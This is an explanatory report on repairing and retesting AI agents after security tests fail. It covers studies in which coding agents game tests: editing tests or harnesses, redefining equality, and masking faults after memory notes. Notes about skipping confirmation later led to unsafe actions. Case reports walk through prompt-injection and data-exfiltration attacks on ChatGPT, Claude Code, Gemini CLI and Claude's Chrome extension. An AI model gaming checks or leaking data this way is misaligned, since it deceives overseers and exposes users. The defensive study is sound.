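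**The corrected test still fails a known-vulnerable version and passes a known-good one.** Suppose the developer has the program search the mail tool's sent folder instead of the delivery log. The false alarm would disappear, but so would the four calendar leaks, because the calendar tool mails its own invitations. Running the new program on the unrepaired assistant exposes the mistake, because those four cases have to fail. The testers should also switch off the recipient check, which lets the draft go out, and confirm that the program now reports a successful attack. For the known-good version, they can use an assistant with no connection to outside mail. The program should report nothing, whatever drafts that assistant saves.

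A team could satisfy this condition dishonestly by choosing a vulnerable version so crude that any test would fail it. The reviewer should therefore choose the versions and include some whose fault is close to the edit, as Wu and colleagues did with their pasted comments. A run that crashes shouldn't count as a detected attack.

**The team rescores earlier results, including the passes.** The old program searched stored messages, so it could have missed a message that the assistant sent and then deleted. If the delivery log shows such a message, the pass becomes a failure. For the draft case, the testers also have to run any remaining attempts before they can call it a pass. They stop each case at the first successful attempt, so the false alarm may have ended this one before the assistant had faced all ten.

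Rescoring applies a correction evenly, but doesn't stop a team from looking only for errors that hurt its score. To guard against that, the reviewer can examine a random sample of passes as closely as the failures.

**The team publishes the old and new scores.** If no other result changes, the assistant goes from 6 failures in 200 cases to 5, or from 3% to 2.5%, and still fails the test. A team could technically comply by advertising the new score and leaving the old one in an appendix. The two totals also don't show which cases changed or why. The discrepancy over the 73.58% was discovered only because Bhagwatkar and colleagues published their detailed results, so the company should publish the verdict on each case under both versions, with the reason for every change.

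## Experiments with AI coding agents told to make failing tests pass

The company could have a coding agent repair the mail assistant by giving it the failed cases and telling it to make them pass. The agent can run the tests repeatedly, but it can't directly measure whether the assistant meets the security requirement, so a change that satisfies only the tests looks the same to the agent as a real repair.

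### Altered tests, altered harnesses and fitted code

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, categorized the shortcuts that one of its coding agents took on programming tasks. An agent can alter the tests, alter the test harness (the scripts that run the tests and report the results), or leave both alone and fit its code to the tests it can read.

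An agent working on the mail assistant could add the attacker's address to the test's list of authorised recipients, alter the harness to mark every case as passed, or write a recipient check that refuses only the addresses in the six failed cases. Restoring the original test files and harness before scoring undoes the first two changes, but only held-out cases would expose the narrow recipient check.

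An automated reviewer looked for such behaviour in the training runs of a model called Qwen-Turbo:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs with this behaviour that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altered harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Code fitted to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Retrieved an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The pass rate for all runs was 59.99%, so only the runs in the last row did better than average. The team had already closed some loopholes, for example by deleting later versions of the code from each project's history. Altering tests may no longer have helped, or the agent may have tried it mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. The correlations fit both explanations.

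The Qwen Team then trained the model with a monitor that examined each run's commands, network access and edits, and penalised shortcuts. On average over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who compared only pass rates would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts.

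The same monitor guided the training and measured its success, so any shortcut it missed counted as a clean pass. The patterns the team lists mostly involve looking up the original fix, and the improvement may not carry over to altered tests.

### Tests that contradict the specification

It is often hard to tell from a passing solution whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests to contradict the written specification. The agent's instructions give the specification priority and forbid changes to the tests, so every pass violates those instructions.

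Zhong and colleagues changed tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected value. In one task, the correct count of numbers in a given range is two, but the altered test requires three. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, they then ran each altered test on the original program and on the known correct solution, and discarded the test if either program passed.

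OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench tasks involve a single file, and the agent had no tools for them. Either difference could explain the lower rate.

Besides editing the tests, agents wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected answer. Some redefined the "equals" comparison so that it always returned true. Others counted calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call, so that two contradictory tests would both pass. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

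Newer models have since replaced all of these. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five later Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs, and Fable 5 in 18%. Opus 4.1 had cheated in 50% of runs in the 2025 experiment.

This apparent improvement depends on how one counts unfinished runs. Liang and colleagues stopped each run after 300 messages and counted the stopped runs as honest. Among the finished runs, the cheating rate was 88% for Opus 4.7, 60% for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, 30% for Sonnet 5 and 22% for Fable 5. About two thirds of Opus 4.7's runs must therefore have reached the limit. Excluding the stopped runs exaggerates the cheating, since an agent that refuses to cheat may keep trying until it reaches the limit. But an agent that reaches the limit hasn't stopped to report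 the contradiction either. The five models don't include Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, so the rates for Anthropic's most recent models could differ.

### Instructions, access to tests and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues measured how much several safeguards reduce cheating. The easiest to add is a stricter prompt. Every prompt they tested forbade modifying the tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape the code around the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. It cut o3's rate from more than 85% under the looser prompts to 33%.

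The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real repair work. There, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original LiveCodeBench problems, so a team loses little by using the strict one, but it shouldn't rely on wording alone.

If the tests are read-only, the agent can run them but can't edit them. This restriction helped most with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access can't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test input.

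Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The low cheating rate is weak evidence that the agents were unwilling to cheat, because an agent can hardly aim for a wrong answer it has never read. Removing the opportunity to cheat may still be enough for a security team.

When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

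The most effective safeguard that left the tests visible gave agents a way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a fixed phrase calling for human intervention if they found an error in the task, and submitting it ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so a team should test this safeguard on the model it uses. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell slightly.

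The strict prompt already told agents to stop when they found a contradiction. But in the main experiment, the software kept returning failed tests for a fixed number of turns, whatever the agent wrote. Part of GPT-5's 54% is therefore probably due to the agent having no way to stop.

A team can also have another language model read the transcripts for signs of cheating. Such monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. They are useful in addition to blocking the agent from editing the tests, but they miss too much cheating to replace that restriction.

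### Notes from earlier test repairs

Many coding agents keep notes between sessions, and a note about a legitimate repair can lead to a bad repair later. Liang and colleagues first gave agents 20 small maintenance tasks in which the program was right and the test was out of date. The project's history showed that the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose. The agent could not edit the program, so the proper repair was to update the test. After each session, the agent revised a note to itself. One agent wrote that the program file is frozen and that "when a test disagrees, update the test".

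Liang and colleagues then ran 50 new cases in which, this time, the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard. The agent still could not edit the program, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem. They counted a case as "masked" if the agent's final version of the test no longer detected the fault.

In one case, a permission check gave any role it didn't recognise full administrator rights, including the right to delete. Five Claude models with notes from ten earlier sessions masked this fault in 33 of 60 runs. Without notes, they masked it in none of 15 runs. In 30 of those 33 runs, they rewrote the test to require that an unknown role be able to delete. If a developer later repaired the permission check, this test would fail, and the developer might think the repair was wrong.

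Each model had only six notes, and Liang and colleagues tried each note twice on the permission case. The 60 runs are therefore far from 60 independent trials. The results over all 50 cases are a better guide:

| Model | Masked without memory | Masked with full transcripts of earlier sessions | Masked with its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
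| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol masked 36% of the faults without a note and 96% with one. Fable 5's rate was low partly because a safety classifier ended 39% of its sessions that included a note. In the rest of those sessions, Fable 5 masked 8.7% of the faults.

Full transcripts did no harm, except with Sonnet 4.6. A transcript contains the reason updating the test was right, for example that the developers had changed the program deliberately. A short note can leave out that reason and keep only the rule, and an agent that follows the rule exactly will be wrong whenever the circumstances differ.

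Even so, the strength of the effect is uncertain. Opus 4.8 masked 8.0% of the faults after five sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. There is no obvious reason why masking would fall after more practice. With six notes per setting, one or two badly worded notes could explain the peak at ten sessions. The evidence for the basic effect is much stronger, since Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each masked more than half of the faults after a single session.

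In 79% of the masked tests, the agent kept the same check but changed the expected answer to the faulty one. In another 20%, it changed the input to one that didn't trigger the fault. No Claude model deleted a test or an assertion (a line that states what must be true) after ten sessions, so a reviewer who only counted tests and assertions would have missed all of these changes.

The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%, Opus 4.7's by 19 percentage points, Sonnet 5's by 16 and Sonnet 4.6's by 4. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19% over all runs, but from 22% to 34% among the runs it finished.

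Notes about other matters also carried over to other tasks. In a separate experiment, users told the agent during minor chores, such as deleting an old file, to stop asking for confirmation. With the resulting notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without notes, each model did so in less than 1%. No attacker took part in any of these experiments, so a filter that looks for malicious text would have found nothing in the notes.

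### Security repairs that pass the tests

An agent can also leave a system insecure without cheating. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for "silent failures", which are security repairs that pass the available tests but leave a vulnerability or add one. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable results. Four of the frameworks divide the work between several agents, such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer.

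They took the results that ran and passed the functional tests, and put them through two security checks. One was a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. The other was a score that rises when a dangerous function appears, rises further when user input is present too, and falls when the code contains protections. Together these flagged 252 results, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures:

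| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A needed protection is missing | 82 | The agent limits the length of the input but still passes it to a system command |
| The repair adds a new weakness | 52 | The agent writes a secret key into the code |
| The protection is incomplete | 36 | The agent checks a file path as plain text, which an attacker can get around |

Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the 170 as critical. In the frameworks with a reviewer agent, the reviewer rarely flagged the flaw. In one case, the planner did not require that file paths stay inside a safe folder, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because it worked.

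This doesn't show how often reviewers catch flaws in general, because the 170 exclude cases where a reviewer noticed a flaw and the engineer repaired it. The 170 also can't be used to estimate a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures. Every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A current model would probably avoid some of the simpler mistakes.

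On 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of weakness, and these account for 107 of the 170 failures. The cause could be the shared model or the tasks. Either way, a team that has one agent check another's repair can't assume that the agents' mistakes are independent.

Newer models also leave many vulnerabilities unrepaired. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, built 353 artificial software projects, each with several planted vulnerabilities, and asked nine models to find and repair the vulnerabilities. The agents could run tests of ordinary behaviour but could not see the tests that attacked the program. The best combination of model and agent software, which used GLM-5.3, fully repaired 28.33% of the projects. This standard is demanding, since a single remaining vulnerability or broken function counts as failure.

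Luo and colleagues classified the 253 failures in one set of 353 repairs. In the most common type, with 96 cases, the repair protected some of the affected code but left other paths open. In 58 cases, the agent misidentified the cause or its location. Another 24 repairs broke something that had worked.

One repair by Claude Opus 4.8 shows how an agent's own test can mislead it. The program was supposed to accept changes to its settings only if the request contained the current version number and a fresh nonce, a value that may be used only once, so that an attacker could not record a valid request and send it again. The agent repaired some other checks but left out the one for used nonces. It then wrote a test that sent the same request twice, and the program rejected the second request as expected.

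The version check rejected the second request because the first had changed the settings, which made the second's version number out of date. When Luo and colleagues sent a request with the current version number and the already-used nonce, the program accepted it and changed a setting from 22 to 99. The version check had masked the missing nonce check, much as one enforcement layer can mask another. A request meant to test a single check has to satisfy all the others.

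This is one example, and Luo and colleagues don't estimate how common the mistake is. But the mail assistant's tests could easily contain it. If the attacker's address in a test belonged to a domain that the fake mail server couldn't find, no message would arrive and the recipient check would appear to work.

Some incomplete repairs withstood even the hidden attacks. Of the 100 repairs in the set that passed every test, a security expert judged 8 incomplete. The expert examined only repairs for which two language-model judges' scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so the true number may be higher.

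### From impossible tasks to ordinary repairs

An agent can pass ImpossibleBench's tests only by cheating, whereas an ordinary failing test usually reveals a fault the agent can repair. The benchmark's cheating rates therefore apply only to tests that are wrong. If 5% of a team's failing tests were wrong and the agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 2.5% of all failing tests.

Agents also take shortcuts on solvable tasks. Before the new training, the Qwen Team's monitor detected shortcuts in 31% to 51% of runs on the three versions of SWE-bench. These figures cover one developer's model at one stage of training, and they include runs where the agent looked up the original fix, which an employer might not mind. A repair that is possible but too hard for the agent may also put it in much the same position as an impossible one.

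Liang and colleagues' results without notes are more reassuring. The agent could not edit the faulty program, and its instructions did not forbid changing the test, which was the only way to get a pass. The five Claude models still masked the fault in at most 12% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol masked it in 36%, which is less reassuring, but on ImpossibleBench it declined to finish in more than 96% of runs, with or without notes. It may have declined for reasons unrelated to the test, so these were not necessarily principled refusals.

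Some edits to tests are legitimate. In the maintenance tasks that produced the harmful notes, updating the test was correct. The Qwen Team also found programming tasks whose tests checked behaviour unrelated to the request or required a typo in the output. These faulty tasks were much more common among those its model never solved, so a test that keeps failing should be checked along with the code. An agent that could never question a test would sometimes have to break working code to pass it.

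### Delegating the mail assistant's repair

One of the mail assistant's six failures, the unsent draft, came from a faulty test. A coding agent could make that case pass only by changing the success check or by stopping the assistant from saving drafts to new addresses, which users need. If the company tells the agent to make all six cases pass, it is asking for a mistaken change along with the five repairs.

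A better instruction is to repair the assistant so that every route for outgoing mail complies with the written security requirement, which the agent should be given. If the agent thinks a test contradicts the requirement, it should be able to stop work on that case and send the evidence to the tester who decides on corrections. The agent needs read access to some failed cases to find the faults. The harness, the success check and the held-out cases should stay on a machine it can't reach, where the testers should score its repair with their own copies.

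Luo and colleagues used a similar separation when they had language models build the SecProbe projects. The agent that wrote the tests could not read the correct solution, and the agents that built the vulnerable program could not open the hidden tests. When a project failed validation, an agent could repair it but was not allowed to weaken the tests. Ordinary code then checked that the tests still detected every planted fault. The system discarded a project after ten unsuccessful rounds.

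The company should also start the agent without notes from earlier test repairs, or require each note to include the circumstances that made the repair right. The second option is weaker because, in Liang and colleagues' experiments on skipping confirmation, even notes that judges rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions about 79% of the time.

If the agent proposes a change to a test, the reviewer should run the changed test on the unrepaired assistant, as with any other correction. That run would have exposed the rewritten permission test, but only to a reviewer who already knew that the permission check was broken. If nobody knows that yet, the reviewer has to compare the test's new expected answer with the written requirement.

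## Case reports: patches to deployed agents and what later testing found

After a vendor patches a flaw in an agent, outside researchers sometimes attack the patched version and publish what they find. Their reports cover products with real users and permissions, and a few follow one flaw through several patches. Most of the patches described here stopped the attack the researcher had reported, but several left another way to do the same harm.

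### ChatGPT's rules on web addresses

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes an attack on people who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. Radware sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT collected personal details from other emails, added them to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and opened the address. The request came from OpenAI's computers and never crossed the network of the user's employer, so the employer's network limits could not have stopped it. Only OpenAI could repair the fault.

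Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI notified Radware of a fix on 3 September, according to CIO Influence (2025). The fix restricted tool calls so that ChatGPT would open URLs only exactly as given and refuse to add anything to them, even when told to. Radware tested the product from outside, so its results don't show whether ordinary code enforced this rule or the model had learned to follow it.

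Radware reported a way around the rule 23 days later. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email lists 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT opens them in the order that spells out the stolen data. ChatGPT never alters an address, so it never breaks the rule, but each choice among the 37 addresses still conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits of information.

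OpenAI had also tried to keep attackers from using ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. Once ChatGPT had read from a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same conversation, and it could not open an attacker's address stored in memory. Radware got past both limits with a shared file that planted an instruction in memory to read a certain email before every answer. The first limit allowed this because ChatGPT used its memory before Gmail, and the second didn't apply because the attacker's addresses were in the email.

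OpenAI repaired this on 16 December, 81 days after Radware's report. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless it appears in a known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. This repair is broader than the earlier one because it checks where the address came from instead of whether ChatGPT changed it. A private list of addresses on an attacker's server should fail this check.

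The new rule may still leave a gap, because an attacker who got a set of pages into the index could perhaps use the choice between them as a code, as before. Radware's account, which ends with the December fix, includes no such attack. Pascal Geenens, Radware's head of threat intelligence, calls guardrails of this kind a quick fix for a specific attack. Radware had a reason to stress the weakness of OpenAI's protections, since it was recruiting testers for its own agent-protection product at the time. The finding itself has better support because, according to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack.

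### Three rounds of repairs to Claude Code Action

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's programming agent inside GitHub. The agent responds to bug reports and proposed changes, which strangers can write, and it runs on a machine that holds passwords and access tokens. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that automates penetration testing, attacked the default configuration in Anthropic's own project. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he explains that he learned from each patch what Anthropic now considered safe, and therefore where to look next.

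Meged described the sequence, which took about three months, at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference:

| Round | What the software approved | Why this was unsafe | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command for uploading code, after 23 checks for suspicious text | One of the command's ordinary options can start another program | Removed most access to shell commands |
| 2 | More than 40 commands that only read files | The software confined only some of them to the project folder, and a public report displayed what the agent had read | Stopped the report from displaying it |
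| 3 | Web requests to about 98 well-known sites | Anyone can publish on one of the sites, and its public download counts reveal which pages the agent requested | Released a fix in version 2.1.163 |

When Meged first reported the file-reading fault in the second round, Anthropic replied that it fell outside the threat model and that the list of commands had never been a security barrier. This was defensible, since reading a file sends nothing to an attacker. Meged then showed that the agent could read a secret and the report would publish it. Anthropic closed off the report as a way to leak secrets but left the agent able to read the file, so for the third round he needed only another way to get the secret out. Confining every reading command to the project folder would have kept the agent from reading those secrets at all.

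The third attack used the same kind of channel as ZombieAgent. The agent made harmless-looking requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the attacker worked out the secret from which download counts had risen. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Claude Code had approved all of huggingface.co, so a request to any page there skipped both the permission prompt and the operator's restrictions on tools. OpenAI's public-index rule may have a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to observe requests to a public page.

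Each of Anthropic's fixes closed the reported hole, and Anthropic paid Meged a bounty every time. But he thinks that paying for each bypass separately encourages a vendor to consider the matter closed when the underlying weakness remains. He recommends that software check safety again wherever it uses a result, because a command that only reads a file is harmless by itself but causes a leak if the next step publishes the output.

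Other researchers have found different faults in the same product. Microsoft (2026) reported that an attacker could steer the agent's file-reading tool towards sensitive files. The researcher RyotaK found that anyone could get past a permission check by registering a bot. Anthropic patched that flaw within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. The security vendor CodeAnt AI later found a fault in version 1.0.185 that let a less privileged user insert text into a run after the software should have stopped accepting it. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that Anthropic rated this fault high severity.

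RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, according to The Hacker News (2026). The number suggests that patching bypasses one by one has not exhausted them. We can't tell whether the system is becoming harder to bypass without knowing how much effort each one took.

### A restriction that Gemini CLI did not enforce

Meged also attacked Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. It has a mode that approves every tool call automatically, which is useful when nobody is present. For work on strangers' bug reports, Google recommended a strict list of permitted commands. But in this mode the agent ignored the details of the list, so an operator who had permitted only `echo`, which prints text, had in effect permitted every command. Google's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates the severity at 10.0, the highest score.

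The operator's rule was correct, so a stricter one would not have helped. The agent failed the first requirement of a reference monitor, that the check must always run. Version 0.39.1 applies the list in automatic mode too.

Google changed a second default in the same update. When the agent ran unattended, earlier versions automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings, even if a stranger had submitted the files. The new version loads those settings only if the operator has marked the folder as trusted.

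Both changes can break legitimate work. The advisory warns that some automated jobs may fail without an error message until their operators extend the list of commands, and that others will not load their settings. Setting one variable restores the old treatment of folders, and the advisory tells operators who handle untrusted input to secure their setup before setting it. Google has removed an unsafe default, but an operator who sets the variable just to get a job running again loses the protection.

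Meged considers Google's response better than a series of separate patches because Google described it as an update to the trust model and so acknowledged a structural problem. His preference is about the design, and neither he nor the advisory reports any attempt to attack version 0.39.1.

OpenAI made a similar structural change after Meged's attack on its programming agent, Codex. An automated job had two stages, and only the second held an access token. The first stage read a stranger's bug report and could leave a file in the shared project folder, and the second stage then loaded that file as instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* identifies the file as AGENTS.md. OpenAI added that file to the list that its sandbox protects, made the sandbox read-only, and gave the two stages separate copies of the project. The separate copies also block files that are not on the list.

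### An AI-written patch for LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies place between their software and various language models. It stores the access keys for those models, so anyone who controls the gateway can steal them. An attacker exploits LiteLLM's flaw CVE-2026-42271 by sending a request directly to the gateway, so it does not involve prompt injection. But the flaw was in software that surrounds a model, and its patch had a familiar weakness.

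Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a fault in how LiteLLM previewed connections to new tool servers before users saved them. The preview started whatever program the request named, on the gateway's own machine. It checked only that the sender had a valid key, so any employee with a low-level key could run any program there.

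LiteLLM version 1.83.7 limited the preview to administrators. As described, this change restricts who may make the request but doesn't stop the preview from starting a program named in it, so the protection depends on the check of the sender's identity. Researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that attackers could exploit the original fault without a key if they also exploited a separate flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. The LiteLLM update also included newer versions of its Starlette components.

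Researchers at TrendAI then examined the patch and found they could still exploit the vulnerability. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish trade magazine, reports that they bypassed the patch in less than a second and that the project's version history showed it was written with AI. The attack presumably took less than a second to run, since finding it must have taken longer. The magazine doesn't explain how the bypass worked or mention a second patch.

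TrendAI's explanation is that language models tend to apply the standard remedy for a type of flaw, which may stop one attack without fixing the cause. This is plausible because restricting a function to administrators is a standard remedy, and it fits the experiments on AI-written repairs, in which agents often protected only part of the affected code. But this is a single patch with no human-written patch for comparison, and people write incomplete patches too.

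A better patch would have helped only some users, because 65% of the 4,459 internet-reachable LiteLLM installations that TrendAI examined ran a version older than the patch. The delay mattered because attackers were exploiting the flaw, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in June 2026. Help Net Security found no details of those attacks.

### An approval step in Claude's Chrome extension

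Anthropic's Chrome extension lets Claude read web pages and act on them, for example by sending an email or sharing a file. It accepts messages from the claude.ai website. According to the browser-security company LayerX, the extension checked that a message came from that site but not which script on the page had sent it. An attacker who got a user to install another extension could use it to run a script on claude.ai and give Claude orders, even if that extension had no special permissions.

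LayerX reported this on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and had merged a fix for an upcoming release that would remove the affected message handler. Version 1.0.70 followed on 6 May. According to LayerX, it kept the handler but required the user to approve Claude's sensitive actions in a side panel that other extensions couldn't control.

LayerX found two ways past the approval step. Users can choose a mode in which Claude acts without asking, and the original attack still worked in that mode. For users who had chosen to be asked, another extension could open a second side panel where Claude acted without asking. LayerX concludes that Anthropic treated the symptom. It recommends accepting messages only from trusted extensions and tying each approval to one action, so that nobody can reuse or forge it.

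The technical part of this claim is detailed, and a flaw in the approval step is unsurprising given what has been reported about Claude Code. The accusation that Anthropic shipped something other than what it promised is weaker, because Anthropic's reply, as LayerX quotes it, refers to "an upcoming extension release", which may not have been version 1.0.70. The approval step may have been a temporary measure.

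Anthropic has said little publicly to settle the matter. It did not respond to CyberScoop's questions for *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged continuing risks and said that no current defence is foolproof, but the newspaper describes the flaw as hidden text in web pages, which is a different problem from the one LayerX reported. The statement therefore can't be taken as an answer to LayerX.

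Later testing suggests that the extension still trusted other programs too readily. TechRadar reports that Manifold Security first reported two flaws on 21 May and found them still unpatched in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. One let any other extension start nine predefined Claude tasks by faking a mouse click, because Anthropic's software didn't check whether a person had clicked. LayerX had been able to send any instruction, so the limit of nine tasks might mean that Anthropic had since narrowed the opening, but the two companies attacked different parts of the extension and neither report establishes this.

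### Blocking an example and removing the path

An attack that steals data has to reach the data and then get it out. A patch removes the path if it takes away either ability, no matter how an attacker words the injection or arranges the steps. OpenAI's first rule for ChatGPT left both abilities in place and prohibited one way of getting data out. The separate project copies for Codex cut the route that carried a stranger's text to the stage with the access token.

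Removing a path usually disrupts users more than a narrow patch does. ChatGPT would have resisted both of Radware's attacks if it could not open links while working with email, but many users want it to look things up. Google's repair stopped some customers' automated jobs. A narrow patch is also faster, and shipping one is reasonable while attackers can use the flaw, but closing the report afterwards is a mistake. The vendor can instead record the harm as the open problem ("text from strangers can cause the agent to reveal a token") and keep the record open until no known route leads to that harm.

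A patch also gives attackers information, as Meged's account shows, so a retest should start from the patch. Testers can list everything the new code treats as safe, then follow each item to the next component that uses it. Meged advises focusing most on places where that component has more privileges than the one that classified the item as safe.

The mail assistant's calendar fault allows either kind of repair. The company planned to extend the recipient check to the calendar tool, which would stop the four attacks that used it. If a document-sharing tool also sends its own notifications, this repair would leave the same fault in that tool. The company could instead put the check in the mail server, which handles every message that the assistant's tools send through the company's system. The server would need the addresses the user had authorised for each request. The check would also not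 cover notifications that an outside document service sends from its own computers, so the testers would have to look for such services and the company would have to restrict them separately.

### Hardening figures and the limits of case reports

Vendors also attack their own agents between releases and strengthen them in response. Unlike the case reports, Anthropic's browser tests of Claude measured how often attacks succeeded. Safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 11 of 129 to none for Opus 5. The safeguards made a large difference in both tests, but the tests used different attacks and units, so their results can't be read as a trend from one model to the next.

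These figures would not have revealed the fault that LayerX reported. The browser tests measure whether Claude obeys instructions hidden in web content, but LayerX's instructions arrived through a message channel that the extension already trusted. A vendor could block every attack hidden in web content and still leave such a channel open. Anthropic also ran the tests and published the results itself.

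Case reports can't show how often repairs succeed, because people seldom publish the successful ones. A researcher who attacks a patch and fails has no bounty to claim and little to write about. Suppose vendors release 100 patches and 90 of them hold. If researchers publish only the ten failures, readers see the same reports they would see if vendors had released only those ten. Successful defences are occasionally mentioned in passing. For example, The Hacker News mentions that an automated attacker tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based code reviewer through a poisoned configuration file, and that Claude detected the attempt and refused.

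For the same reason, it is hard to judge an ordinary user's risk from the reports. Radware gives a 100% success rate for an improved version of its attack but not the number of attempts. RyotaK demonstrated his bot attack only in his own test projects, and there is no public sign that anyone used that exact route against a real target. LiteLLM is the exception among these cases, since a government agency has confirmed real attacks. Google's severity score of 10.0 measures how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, not how many have taken place.

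Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or testing, and showing that a famous vendor's patch failed is good advertising. This may affect which products they examine and how they describe a partial fix. It matters less for whether a bypass works, because others can try to reproduce it, and one working bypass refutes a claim that the path is closed. Vendors have the opposite incentive, to call a repair complete. The Gemini CLI case is among the best supported because Google's own advisory describes the fault and credits Meged and a researcher from another company, Pillar Security, with reporting it.

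## Rules for retesting, exceptions and release after a failed test

The vendors in these cases largely decided for themselves when a flaw counted as repaired. US federal agencies and companies that handle card payments have less freedom, because written rules cover what they must do after a failed security test. These rules go into much more detail about who decides and what goes on record than about which attacks to run.

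### Card payments: correct the finding and repeat the test

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle payment-card data or could affect its security. Card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments decide who must comply, because the standard isn't a law. It might apply to a mail assistant that works in mailboxes containing card numbers.

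Under requirement 11.4.4, a company must correct the exploitable weaknesses that a penetration test (an authorised attack on its own systems) has found, then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. Tests from outside the network must take place at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee but must be organisationally independent. The standard also gives advice under the heading "Good Practice", such as considering how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness, but companies don't have to follow it.

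GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* explains that the retest need only check for the vulnerabilities found in the first test. The company should also repair any new vulnerability the tester finds, although this requirement doesn't make the repair mandatory.

On that reading, what the retest must cover depends on how the testers word a finding. Suppose the mail assistant's testers write that calendar invitations reached the attacker in four cases. Rerunning those four cases would then be enough, and a patch that recognised only those four could pass. If they instead write that some tools can send mail without going through the recipient check, the retest has to include every tool that sends mail.

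The requirement also sets no deadline, because the company corrects each weakness according to its own assessment of the risk. Schellman, a compliance assessor, gives the example of a company whose policy allows six months to fix low-risk findings, and would judge the company by that policy. A company can therefore gain time by rating a finding as low-risk.

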